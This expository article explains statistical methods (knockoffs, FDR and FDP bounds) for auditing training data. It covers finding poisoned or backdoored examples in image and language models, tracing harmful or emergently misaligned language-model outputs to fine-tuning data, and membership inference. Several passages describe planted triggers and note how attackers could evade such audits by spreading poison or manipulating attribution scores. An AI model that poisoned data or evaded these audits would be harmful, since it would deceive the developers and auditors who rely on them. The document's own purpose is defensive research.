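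One of their simulations shows how the AME differs from the leave-one-out effect. The output is 1 if at least two of three particular examples are in the training set, and 0 otherwise. Deleting any one of the three from the full set leaves the other two, so the output stays at 1 and each example has a leave-one-out effect of zero. In a random subset, adding one of them changes the output from 0 to 1 when exactly one of the other two is present, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over the four values of p above, this gives each example an AME of 0.4. If p is instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the average is 1/3, which is the example's Shapley value, its share under a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players.

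### From random subsets to a list

The auditor draws a probability p and includes each example in a subset independently with that probability. The auditor then trains a model (a submodel) on the subset and records its score for the wrong label. Lin and colleagues repeated this c × k × log₂ N times, where N is the number of candidates, k is the number of poisoned ones (which a real auditor would have to guess), and c is a constant that they set between 8 and 48 in their main results.

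For 50 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and c = 16, the formula gives about 12,500 submodels. Training one took 108.5 seconds, so training them all one after another would take about 16 days. Fine-tuning the original model on each subset instead took 7.9 seconds. The same submodels can be used to investigate many predictions, because the subsets do not depend on the prediction. For the chatbot with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, if 100 of them were drivers, the formula would give about 21,000 fine-tuning runs.

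Next, the auditor regresses the submodels' scores on the coin flips. Each example gets a column of numbers, with one entry per submodel:

x = 1 / (√v × p) if the subset contains the example, and −1 / (√v × (1 − p)) if it does not,

where v is the average of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the possible values of p. Lin and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the regression coefficient of example n equals AME(n)/√v. Ordinary regression cannot estimate 50,000 coefficients from 12,500 submodels, so they use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets most of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few examples have a sizeable effect, which is a reasonable assumption for a small number of planted images but less so for ordinary predictions.

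Some coefficients will be positive by chance, and the auditor uses knockoffs to find out how large these can be. For every example and every submodel, the auditor flips a second coin with the same p, records the result and ignores it when building the subset. The column of second flips has the same statistical properties as the column of first flips, but it cannot have affected any model. The auditor includes both columns in the regression.

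The method comes from *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) and requires the analyst to know the joint distribution of the variables. This requirement is often doubtful in other applications, such as genetics, where analysts have to estimate the distribution. Here it holds by design, because the auditor randomly chose which examples to include in each subset and so knows the distribution exactly.

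If b is the coefficient of an example and b′ that of its knockoff, the auditor computes

W = max(b, 0) − max(b′, 0).

A positive W means that the example beat its knockoff, and a negative W means that the knockoff won. A null example is equally likely to win or lose. The number of knockoffs that win by at least some margin t is therefore a cautious estimate of how many null examples win by that margin. The auditor chooses the smallest t for which

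(number of examples with W ≤ −t) / (number of examples with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

and flags every example with W ≥ t.

Knockoffs clearly made the flags more accurate when the data contained few poisoned images. With 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, LASSO alone found 64.0% of them, and 79.9% of its flags were correct. Adding knockoffs raised the share of correct flags to 95.3%, while the share of poisoned images found fell only to 58.8%.

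### Results on poisoned data

Lin and colleagues planted the poisoned examples themselves, so they could check every flag. In the table, precision is the share of flags that are correct, and recall is the share of poisoned candidates that the method found. Both are averaged over several wrong predictions. The last column gives a rough average number of flagged examples, calculated from the other figures.

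| Data and attack | Candidates | Poisoned | Submodels | Precision | Recall | Flags per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, imperceptible changes | 4,960 images | 10 | from scratch | 96.1% | 100% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 50,000 images | 50 | from scratch | 96.9% | 54.4% | 28 |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 50,000 images | 50 | fine-tuned | 97.5% | 87.1% | 45 |
| CIFAR-10, red square | 49,970 images | 20 | from scratch | 95.3% | 58.8% | 12 |
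| CIFAR-10, red square | 49,970 images | 20 | fine-tuned | 99.0% | 64.8% | 13 |
| EMNIST handwriting, false labels | 3,578 writers | 10 | from scratch | 100% | 78.9% | 8 |
| ImageNet photographs, watermark | 5,025 web sources | 5 | fine-tuned | 100% | 78.0% | 4 |
| Amazon book reviews, trigger sentence | 1,000 groups of reviews | 11 | fine-tuned | 99.0% | 97.3% | 11 |

In the last three rows, a candidate is a source, such as a writer or a website, rather than a single example. The five poisoned ImageNet sources contained 100 poisoned images, 20 each, while the average source has about 240 images. A list of sources can therefore have an FDP of zero even if most of the images in those sources are clean, and deleting the flagged sources would delete those clean images too.

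Lin and colleagues also planted three attacks at once in CIFAR-10, each with 20 images and the mark in a different place. For 20 wrong predictions from each attack, they tested whether the method found the images behind that attack. Precision was 96.3%, 97.4% and 97.1%, and recall was 65.5%, 89.5% and 71.3%. SCAn, a tool that looks for poisoned images as outliers, put nearly all 60 in a single group with many clean images. Even a list of exactly those 60 would be two-thirds false as an account of one prediction, because only 20 belong to the attack that caused it. This experiment is the paper's best evidence that the method flags the images that caused a prediction, not just anything odd in the data.

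Estimates of the leave-one-out effect did much worse. With 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, influence functions placed only two of them among the 190 highest scores. More accurate estimates would not have solved the problem, because leaving out a poisoned image often had almost as small a measured effect as leaving out a clean one.

### What "correct" means in these experiments

Lin and colleagues counted a flag as correct if they had poisoned the example, whether or not the example affected the prediction. Their precision figures therefore measure the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, while the knockoff guarantee concerns whether flagged examples have an effect.

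Lin and colleagues tested the second claim more directly on ordinary CIFAR-10 predictions, without an attack. They deleted the flagged images and retrained the model six times. The model's confidence in the original label fell, whereas deleting random images of the same class did not lower it. The predicted label often stayed the same, which they attribute to the many other images of the class that support it. An example can therefore have a real average effect over random subsets even if deleting it, or the whole flagged list, would not change the predicted label.

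The averages also leave out empty lists. Including them, with an FDP of zero, would have raised the average precision, so leaving them out is the stricter choice. But excluding empty lists can make a method that rarely finds anything look perfect. In one experiment with 20 poisoned images and too few fine-tuned submodels, precision was 100% and recall was 0.8%. A single correct flag gives a recall of 5%, so at least five in six lists must have been empty.

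For six selected predictions in the experiment with 20 poisoned images, Lin and colleagues report individual results from the subsets with p = 0.4. Their precision and recall figures imply that three of the lists of flagged examples had one false flag each, out of 11, 12 and 4 flags, and that the other three, with 2, 3 and 8 flags, had none. The FDP ranged from zero to 25%.

### The modified false discovery rate

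The threshold rule does not control the ordinary FDR. With V false flags among R flags, *Panning for Gold* proves that it guarantees

E[V / (R + 1/q)] ≤ q.

This is the modified FDR. (The formula that Lin and colleagues print appears to count the correct flags in the numerator, presumably by mistake.) The extra 1/q in the denominator makes little difference to a long list and a lot to a short one. If the list always had R flags, the guarantee would become

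E[V] ≤ q × (R + 1/q) = qR + 1,

which is one more false flag than the ordinary FDR would allow. With q = 0.1 and 12 flags, this permits 2.2 false flags on average, or 18% of the list. For 100 flags it is 11%, and for five flags it is 30%.

*Panning for Gold* also gives a stricter rule, knockoffs+, which adds one to the number of knockoff wins before dividing and controls the ordinary FDR. At q = 0.1, any nonempty list it returns has at least ten flags. The ImageNet experiment had five poisoned sources, so any such list would include at least five clean ones. Lin and colleagues chose the rule with the weaker guarantee because it works better when there are few examples to find.

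In most of their experiments, they set q to 0 to keep false flags to a minimum. Controlling the modified FDR then guarantees nothing, because the denominator is infinite and the ratio is zero for any list. The rule still makes sense, however. At q = 0 it flags every example that beat its knockoff by a larger margin than any knockoff beat its example, and this has a much more useful guarantee.

### Counting coin flips to bound one list

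Suppose the auditor ranks all candidates by the size of W, ignoring its sign, and goes down the ranking until a knockoff wins. The candidates above that point are the flags. *Panning for Gold* proves that, whatever the sizes of the W values, the signs of the null ones are independent flips of a fair coin. For the list to contain five or more null examples, the five highest-ranked null examples must all have beaten their knockoffs, and the probability of this is

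(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%.

The true drivers cannot make this more likely. They sit between the null examples, and if one loses to its knockoff, the list only ends sooner. The probability of four or more false flags can be as high as 1/16, or about 6%. The auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the list contains at most four false flags.

*Familywise Error Rate Control via Knockoffs* (Janson and Su, 2015) proved this result for linear regression and showed that such a list contains at most one false flag on average. *Panning for Gold* notes that the method also works with the kind of knockoffs used here.

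With 20 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the lists had about 12 flags. For a list of 12, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 4 flags are false, an FDP of at most 33%. On average, fewer than 5% of these flags were on clean images, but calculating that requires knowing which images were poisoned. The limit of four stays the same for longer lists, so for 45 flags the FDP is at most 9%. The bound gives no information for the ImageNet lists, which had only about four flags, although every flag in that experiment was correct.

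The 95% describes how often the method is right over repeated audits, not the probability that this list of 12 has at most four false flags. If every candidate were null, all 12 flags would be false, but the chance of getting 12 or more flags would be only 1 in 4,096.

"Repeated audits" here means new coin flips for the same training data and the same prediction, so shared factors do less damage than in the gene-expression studies, where one factor could push thousands of null genes past the cut-off together. A quirk of the data or the model gives no null example an advantage over its own knockoff, because only the auditor's coin flips distinguish the two. The guarantee fails if the auditor draws knockoffs several times and keeps the list that looks best, which is easy to do because new knockoffs require no retraining.

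### Bounds for every threshold

The limit of four applies to a list that ends at the first knockoff win. An auditor may want to go further down the ranking to catch more drivers. Janson and Su's method allows this if the auditor decides in advance how many knockoff wins to pass. Katsevich and Ramdas give a bound that holds at every point in the ranking at once, so the auditor can choose the point after seeing the results. With probability at least 1 − a,

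V ≤ c × (1 + number of knockoff wins so far), where c = log(1/a) / log(2 − a),

for every list along the ranking. For a = 0.05, c is about 4.5. Since V is a whole number, the auditor can round the bound down. The table compares the two bounds at 95% confidence.

| Knockoff wins passed | Most false flags, stopping point fixed in advance | Most false flags, stopping point chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
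| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | 9 | 17 |

At the first knockoff win, the freedom to choose afterwards costs nothing. By the fourth, it nearly doubles the bound.

The formula also bounds the FDP of a knockoffs+ list whose FDR is controlled at q. Knockoffs+ keeps (1 + knockoff wins)/R at or below q, so the FDP is at most about 4.5 × q with 95% confidence. At q = 0.1, that bound is 45%. Markov's inequality, which uses only the FDR, guarantees only that the chance of the FDP reaching 45% is at most 22%, while the formula lowers that limit to 5%.

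With either bound, an auditor needs at least 40 flags to claim an FDP of at most 10% with 95% confidence, because neither bound on the number of false flags is ever below four. Katsevich and Ramdas had the same problem with genetic data from UK Biobank, a health study of half a million people. An earlier knockoff analysis at an FDR of 10% had listed 3,284 regions of the genome for height and 50 for diabetes. When they required an FDP of at most 10% with 95% confidence, 1,670 regions remained for height and none for diabetes. When they allowed an FDP of up to 20%, they kept 44 of the diabetes regions.

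Later papers tightened these bounds. Ebadi, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the FDP in competition-based control of the FDR*, start from the fact that the number of null wins before the d-th knockoff win is at most about d on average, with a standard deviation of √(2d). One of their two bounds is

V ≤ d + z × √(2d),

where simulation supplies a value of z that makes the bound hold at every d up to a chosen maximum. If z were 4, the bound at d = 100 would be about 157 false flags, compared with 448 from Katsevich and Ramdas's formula. The gain is therefore largest for long lists. Ebadi and colleagues also remark that controlling the FDR at some level is much like controlling the FDP at the same level with only 50% confidence.

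Li, Maathuis and Goeman (2022), in *Simultaneous false discovery proportion bounds via knockoffs and closed testing*, proved that Katsevich and Ramdas's knockoff bound is a special case of a more general method, and that this method never gives a worse bound and can give a better one. Their bounds also cover lists that do not follow the ranking. In the simplest version, if at most four of the original 12 flags are false, then any other list has at most four false flags plus the number of its entries from outside the 12. An auditor who drops two of the 12 flags after reading them can claim at most 4 false flags out of 10, and one who instead adds three examples to the 12 can claim at most 7 out of 15. Meah, Blanchard and Roquain (2024), in *False discovery proportion envelopes with m-consistency*, provide further bounds for the same settings, including knockoffs.

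An auditor who knows in advance what false discovery proportion is acceptable can use an exceedance guarantee. *Competition-based control of the false discovery proportion* (2020) describes a procedure that provides this guarantee. It goes down the ranking and compares the number of knockoff wins with precomputed limits.

More knockoffs per candidate would also help with short lists. With M knockoffs each, a null candidate scores higher than all of its own with probability 1/(M + 1). *Summary Statistics Knockoffs Inference with Family-wise Error Rate Control* (2023) uses M = 19 in a genetic setting, so the chance of any false discovery before the first knockoff outscores its candidate is at most 1/20. In an audit of training data, the extra knockoffs would be extra coin flips, with no further retraining. But the regression for CIFAR-10 would grow from 100,000 columns to a million, and weaker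 drivers would often score below at least one of their 19 knockoffs. Nobody seems to have tried this on training examples.

### Attribution research since 2022

All these bounds need only the W values, so Lin and colleagues could have reported one for each of their lists without training another model. Later work on attribution has often addressed other problems. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a group of examples by how much more uncertain the model's prediction becomes without them. The paper evaluates the method by its sensitivity to removing examples and its ability to retrieve known sources and select small, useful training sets. Such tests can show that one ranking is better than another, but not how many entries in a new list are false.

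In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study how an example changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs, since training twice on the same data can produce different models. They found examples that change this distribution drastically without necessarily changing its average. The AME is a difference between averages, so it would miss an example that leaves the average unchanged. This could be a serious gap when a harmful output appears in only a few training runs. It does not invalidate the bounds on false flags, however, because random variation between submodels affects an example and its knockoff alike.

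Attackers may also try to mislead the audit. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) points out that research on attribution rarely considers participants who deliberately manipulate their scores. An attacker could spread the poison over thousands of examples with tiny effects. LASSO would probably estimate most of these effects as zero, so the audit would miss most of the poisoned examples. It would be much harder to fill the list of flagged examples with ones that have no effect, because the attacker cannot influence the auditor's coin flips.

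A driver must have an effect above a stated size. In the knockoff method, an example is null only if its presence makes no difference to the output, given which other examples are in the subset. Flagging an example with a tiny effect therefore counts as correct, even if the effect is too small to make the example a driver.

An auditor who flags 12 images before the first knockoff win could truthfully report: "With 95% confidence, at most four of these 12 training images have no effect on this prediction when we retrain the model on random subsets of the data. We have not shown that anyone planted them, or that deleting them would correct the prediction."

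## Harmful outputs of language models: ranked lists with no error rate

Retraining a language model thousands of times usually takes too much compute, so researchers who trace a harmful output back to training data mostly work from a single trained model. They score and rank every training example, then list the top 100 or so. In tests with planted examples, some of these lists have been almost perfect and others almost entirely wrong. An auditor cannot tell from the scores which kind of list they have.

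### How attribution methods score examples

Most of these methods try to estimate the leave-one-out effect. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, write the effect of a training example z′ on an output z as

τ = L(z; model trained without z′) − L(z; model trained on all the data).

L is the loss, which is high when the model assigns the output a low probability. If z is the chatbot's dangerous answer, a positive τ means that z′ made this answer more likely. The auditor would have to retrain the model 10,000 times to compute τ directly for 10,000 examples.

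Influence functions replace the retraining with calculus. Instead of deleting the example, imagine adding a tiny extra weight ε to it during training. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out the derivation. If the trained parameters minimise the average loss, the extra weight shifts the minimum by −ε × H⁻¹∇L(z′). Here ∇L(z′) is the gradient of the example, and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around the minimum. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the output gives the change in the output's loss per unit of weight, which is the influence:

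I(z′, z) = −∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z′).

Deleting one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted leave-one-out effect is −I/n.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum, which is doubtful for a large language model. H has one row and one column for every parameter, so for a model with billions of parameters researchers have to approximate it, often with a method called EK-FAC. Methods that need less computation leave H out and compare the two gradients directly, usually by the cosine of the angle between them. LESS refines this approach. Other methods ignore gradients and look for training texts that resemble the output, either in the model's internal activations (representation similarity) or in the words they share (BM25, a standard search algorithm). Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with influence functions and 57 seconds with a simple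 filter based on activations. But the survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025) notes that representation similarity finds related data without establishing causation.

Each of these methods gives every example a score, but none gives the distribution of scores among null examples, which an auditor would need to compute a p-value. Any dataset has 100 highest-scoring examples, even if none of them had any effect.

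Training examples can also score high for reasons unrelated to the harm. Kowal and colleagues asked a fine-tuned model about revenge, and it recommended a black-market weapon, with asides about identity checks and free-speech law. Influence functions traced this answer mainly to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. They propose measuring influence on a direction in the model's activations that represents an "evil" trait. This method pointed to examples about crime and conspiracy theories, which sounds more plausible but doesn't show that those examples caused the answer. In three of their four datasets, the scores from the two methods had a correlation of only about 0.4.

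### How much of a top-100 list can be false

Researchers can measure the false discovery proportion (FDP) of such a list if they plant the harmful examples themselves. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) mixed 250 harmful examples with 4,750 clean ones, fine-tuned several models on them, and ranked the examples by their scores for harmful answers. The table shows the average share of false flags for Llama 2 7B, counting a flag as false if it marks a clean example. DataInf is a fast approximation to influence functions, and RepT is the paper's own method, which combines activations with their gradients.

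| Method | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataInf | 100% | 99.7% | 97.2% |
| Influence functions | 99.9% | 94.4% | 90.0% |
| LESS | 9.6% | 57.5% | 76.0% |
| RepT | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.2% |

Picking examples at random would give 95% false flags, so the top 100 from influence functions were hardly better than chance. The first ten flags from LESS were mostly right, but three quarters of its top 250 were false.

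RepT's 0.4% comes from one mixture, in which the harmful examples looked quite different from the clean ones, so an audit that uses RepT can't simply report that figure as its error rate. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the two look alike in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods. They added fewer than 100 unsafe examples to 10,000 ordinary conversations and, in a harder version, also added between 66 and 121 conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve, which is roughly its average precision over all useful list lengths (1 is perfect). The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B and include two safety classifiers, which judge the text of an example and ignore the trained model.

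| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Cosine between gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| WildGuard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |

The performance of representation similarity fell from nearly perfect to well below that of both classifiers. The attribution methods' top-100 lists contained many refusals, which resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style. Refusals are false flags if the claim is that the flagged examples are unsafe. They are probably also false flags if the claim is that the flagged examples drive harmful outputs, since developers add refusals to make models safer.

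In both versions of this test, the best method was a simple baseline that doesn't estimate an effect on the model. But when Jiao and colleagues traced facts to their sources after altering names so that shared words no longer identified the source, the cosine between gradients found 63% of the relevant examples in the top 50 for the same model, compared with 31% for BM25. Representation similarity did about as well as the gradients, at 62.5%. Jiao and colleagues conclude that no method is best at every task, so an auditor can't use a benchmark's error rate unless the benchmark closely resembles the audit.

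A fixed list length can also make false flags unavoidable. The three unsafe datasets in *DATE-LM* contain 97, 70 and 66 examples, so a list of 100 must include at least 3, 30 or 34 false flags, respectively.

### High recall with a high false discovery proportion

Many papers on attribution report the recall of their lists. For *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) used language models to help write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events. They further trained nine language models on these articles and asked questions that each article answers. The task for an attribution method was to rank the articles by how well they supported each response. Some questions were plain, and others used role-play, irrelevant text or indirect wording. The training data also included altered versions of articles that kept the topic and much of the wording but lacked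 the facts needed for the answer.

Their measure, Recall@10, is the share of responses for which a correct source appears among the top ten documents. Averaged over all models and kinds of question, it was 37.3% for the best of eleven search methods and 52.2% for a ranking model that they trained for the task. (The abstract on Microsoft's website gives 35.0% for the best of seven search methods.)

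Suppose that a response has only one true source. A list of ten that contains it has nine false flags, and a list that misses it has ten. The average FDP is therefore

1 − Recall@10 / 10,

which is 96.3% for the best search method and 94.8% for the trained model. Even with perfect recall it would be 90%. In the benchmark itself the FDP can be lower, because paraphrases of the source also count as correct and several of them may appear in the same list.

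Recall is the right measure for someone who intends to read all ten documents, and raising it from 37% to 52% saves a lot of searching. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier intend their method to be used this way. They caution that a high rank is not a definitive causal claim, and they name calibrated confidence as a goal for future work. The list would be a poor basis for deleting the ten documents or accusing their publishers.

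### Removing the whole list and retraining

Researchers most often try to confirm a list by deleting all the flagged examples, retraining the model and checking whether the harmful behaviour has become rarer. This tests whether the list as a whole has an effect but does not measure the FDP.

Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025) carried out an audit of this kind in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*. They took 41,573 harmless conversations, added about 65 unsafe ones from the XSTest dataset and 121 safe responses to unsafe requests, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the combined data. In their method, DABUF, a safety classifier picks out fewer than 200 suspicious examples, which people then check. DABUF then ranks the whole dataset by how closely each example's gradient matches those of the confirmed unsafe examples. For DABUF and each of several other tools, Pan and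 colleagues removed the 100 top-ranked examples, retrained the model, and tested it on 20 unsafe prompts.

| Deleted list | False flags among 100 | Prompts with an unsafe response, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81 | 5 |
| GradSafe | 55 | 5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 43 | 10 |
| WildGuard | 41 | 3 |
| DABUF | 43 | 1 |

The lists from Llama Guard and DABUF had the same FDP, 43%. Deleting the Llama Guard list did not change the number of unsafe responses, while deleting the DABUF list removed nearly all of them. Deleting the OpenAI list, which had 81 false flags, halved the number. With only 20 prompts and some variation between training runs, these differences may be partly due to luck. Still, a list's FDP was not enough to work out what effect deleting it would have.

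A flag in this table is false if the example is not one of the planted unsafe ones. A list can contain many unsafe examples and still miss the ones that matter most. A second experiment by Pan and colleagues, on gender bias in predicting occupations, shows a similar mismatch. Half of the 100 examples that a general text-similarity tool flagged were biased, but deleting them increased the gender gap in Llama 3 8B from 0.16 to 0.28.

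A list of supposed drivers has the same problem, because the drop in harmful answers after deleting it doesn't show how many of its examples are drivers. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 25% of test prompts, and a driver is any training example that adds at least 0.1 percentage points to that rate. One list of 100 examples has ten drivers that add 2 points each and 90 examples with no effect. Another has 100 drivers that add 0.2 points each. If the effects add up, deleting either list lowers the rate to 5%, but the first list has an FDP of 90% and the second has an FDP of zero.

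A list of flagged examples can pass the removal test even when most of its flags are false. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a model on OASST1, a public collection of conversations of which about 2–3% are toxic. Training on all the English conversations gave the model a score of about 2.3 for "evil" on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on only the 5% that their activation filter ranked as safest lowered the score to 0.8, and the model followed instructions just as well. This is an impressive way to choose training data, but if someone presented the discarded 95% as a list of toxic conversations, about 97% of the flags would be false, even though removing those conversations lowered the score.

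A list of real drivers can also fail the test. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked it 44 questions, many of them about safety or the model's opinions, and had another model judge ten answers to each. About 45% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was slightly higher when they trained on a random 5% of the examples, or about 300. So deleting a few hundred examples from the full set would probably change nothing, because the thousands that remain are more than enough to cause the behaviour.

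Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples with influence functions, deleted the top 20%, and retrained the model 12 times, using four random starts and three orderings of the data. The misalignment rate fell to about 40%. It barely changed when they deleted a random 20%, and it rose to almost 55% when they deleted the 20% with the lowest scores. The comparison with random deletion is much better evidence than the removal test alone, because it shows that the scores contain information about the examples' effects.

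They also split the ranking into ten equal parts and trained on each separately. Across the ranking, higher-scoring parts generally produced more misalignment. So the scores do more than separate a few extreme examples from the rest, but each of these results describes hundreds of examples at once. Paulo and colleagues point out that they don't know the true effect of any single example and that their method can't detect interactions between examples. Tailor and colleagues describe the same weakness in top-ranked lists generally, because methods that add up individual scores treat near-duplicates as if each contributed separately.

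Labels would not have settled the matter either, because all 5,900 examples contain bad advice. If flagging an example means that it contains bad advice, any list drawn from them has an FDP of zero. In a further experiment, Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, and influence functions did so less well. But influence functions were at least as good as WildGuard at choosing examples whose removal changed the model's behaviour.

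### The smallest effect that counts

For language models, the minimum effect in the definition of a driver is essential. Every training example moves the parameters a little, so almost every example changes the probability of the harmful output by a tiny amount. With enough retraining runs, a test for any effect above zero could correctly flag about half of a dataset, producing a list that has a very low FDP but is useless.

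In the experiment on career advice, deleting 1,180 examples lowered the misalignment rate by about 5 percentage points, or an average of 0.004 points per example. Nearly all of the 1,180 could be drivers if any positive effect counts, but there may be very few if the minimum effect is 0.1 points. As with the poisoned images, an example may also matter more when fewer others remain in the training data.

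The minimum effect largely determines the cost of the test. Suppose that the rate of harmful answers varies between training runs with a standard deviation σ of 2 percentage points. The auditor trains n models with an example and n without it, and compares the average rates. The difference has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). To make this half the size of the minimum effect δ, the auditor needs

n = 8σ² / δ².

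A minimum effect of 1 point requires 32 runs with the example and 32 without. A minimum of 0.1 points requires 3,200 of each, and 0.004 points requires about two million of each.

### Noise between training runs

Nguyen and colleagues measured this kind of noise in 2023 by training image classifiers with and without each of 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10 and recording the effect on 500 test images. For each pairing of a training image with a test image, they tested whether the average effect was zero. If no image had any effect, valid p-values would average about 0.5. The actual average was 0.69 when the models started from different random parameters and 0.49 when only the order of the data varied. In a smaller experiment with 150 handwritten digits, the averages were 0.33 and 0.025, so some effects stood out from the noise, especially when the starting parameters were fixed.

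These models were tiny, and fine-tuning a language model starts from trained parameters, which probably removes some of the randomness. But one result is a reason not to trust a score just because it is stable. In the experiment with digits and different starting parameters, the average p-value was 0.33 for the true effects and 0.003 for the cosine between gradients. The method gave nearly the same scores every time, although the effects it was meant to estimate were often indistinguishable from noise.

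Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between the influence scores from different training runs of the same language model. This suggests that the ranking as a whole is fairly reproducible, but the same errors can recur across runs. Correlations between different models were much lower, at 0.3 to 0.6 for most models on car advice and sometimes below zero on career and educational advice. A list of the training examples that drive one model's behavior is therefore weak evidence about another model, even if both learned from the same data.

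Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, separate the noise from the error of the method. Let f be the output of a model after training on some chosen part of the data, and let g be a method's prediction of it. The average squared error over training runs is

E[(g − f)²] = (g − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²].

A better method can reduce the first term, but the second comes from the randomness of training, and no method that looks only at the data can reduce it. Ilyas and Engstrom remove the second term by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the same data always produce the same model. They then compute the influence exactly by differentiating through the whole training process, without assuming that the model has reached a minimum.

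To test the predictions, they deleted random 1% subsets of the training data and retrained. The correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. For the language model Gemma 2B, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. Because one particular model gave the dangerous answer in the chatbot audit, this method addresses the audit's question more directly than an average over many training runs would.

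A correlation of 0.97 over random subsets does not give the error rate among the top 100. Examples whose effects the method overestimates are more likely to reach the top of the ranking, so their predicted effects will tend to be too high. An auditor could correct for this by retraining without some of the flagged examples, one at a time, and comparing the actual effects with the predictions.

### Testing the flags themselves

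Retraining on random subsets, as in the experiments with knockoffs, can estimate the effects of individual examples. It takes much less compute if the auditor already has a list and only wants to test the flags on it. The first of the two lists above, for example, has ten drivers and 90 bystanders. To test it, the auditor trains 400 new models, each with a fresh random seed, and flips a coin for each flagged example to decide whether to include it in that model's training data. The other 9,900 examples always stay in. Ordinary regression then estimates the effects of all 100 flagged examples together. Since each one is present in about half of the models, the standard error of its effect is about 0.2 points if σ is again 2 points.

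The auditor confirms a flag if its estimated effect is more than 3.1 standard errors above the minimum. If a flag's true effect is at or below the minimum, the chance of confirming it is at most about one in a thousand, so the chance of confirming even one false flag among 100 is at most about 10%. With a minimum of 0.1 points, the cut-off is about 0.7 points. The ten drivers, which add 2 points each, would almost certainly pass. The auditor could then say with 90% confidence that at least ten flags are true and that the FDP is at most 90%.

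That bound is correct but unfavorable for a list that passed the removal test. For the second list, with 100 drivers of 0.2 points each, 400 runs would confirm almost nothing, and the auditor would need 15,000 or more. If the list contains near-duplicates, such as the attacker's fifty copies, a single coin flip should decide whether the whole group is kept or removed in each run. Auditors who can't test every flag could test a random sample of them.

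The auditor has to finalise the list before starting the new runs. Reusing the runs that produced the ranking would favour examples that scored highly by luck.

The accuracy figures above do not cover deliberate manipulation. In 2026, *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* showed that when several parties train a model together, one of them can greatly raise its own attribution score without making the model less accurate. If outsiders contributed to the training data, the auditor should consider that someone may have deliberately raised or lowered some of the scores.

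An auditor whose evidence was as good as the evidence for the career advice could truthfully report: "We ranked 5,900 fine-tuning examples by their estimated influence on misaligned answers. Over 12 training runs, deleting the top 1,180 lowered the rate of such answers from about 45% to 40%, while deleting 1,180 at random barely changed it. We do not know how many of the top 1,180 are false flags."

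## Lists of texts a language model was probably trained on

Authors, publishers and privacy regulators often can't look up a text in a model's training set, because the company keeps the set secret. They can instead test the model to get a list of texts that were probably in the set. Several tests published since 2025 limit the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the average share of wrongly listed texts over many lists. A court or regulator sees only one list, and its share of wrongly listed texts can be higher than the limit.

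Each work on the list can add a large sum to the damages in a copyright lawsuit. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) cites a lawsuit in which the film company Strike 3 accuses Meta of infringing its copyright in at least 2,396 films. The potential damages exceed $350 million, about $150,000 per film.

Researchers call the task membership inference. Texts in the training set are members, and the null examples are the non-members. Most tests score how well the model predicts a text, because a model usually predicts a text better after training on it. A common score is perplexity, which is low when the model gives the text's words a high probability. Simple or formulaic text also has low perplexity, so researchers use other scores meant to correct for this. One compares the perplexity with the text's compressed size. Another, Min-K%,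 uses only the words to which the model gave the lowest probability, because non-members tend to contain a few very unlikely words.

### The share of members among the submitted texts

Studies of membership inference often report how many members a test detects at a low false positive rate, the share of non-members it flags. Suppose a publisher submits 10,000 texts, 1% of which are members, to a test that detects half of the members and has a false positive rate of 1%. The test flags 50 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so about two thirds of the flagged texts are non-members. With the same test, that proportion would be much lower if most of the submitted texts were members.

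| Members among 10,000 texts | True flags | False flags | Share of the list that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 99 | 66% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 90 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 50 | 2% |

In general, if π is the share of members, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the false share is about

(1 − π)f / ((1 − π)f + πd).

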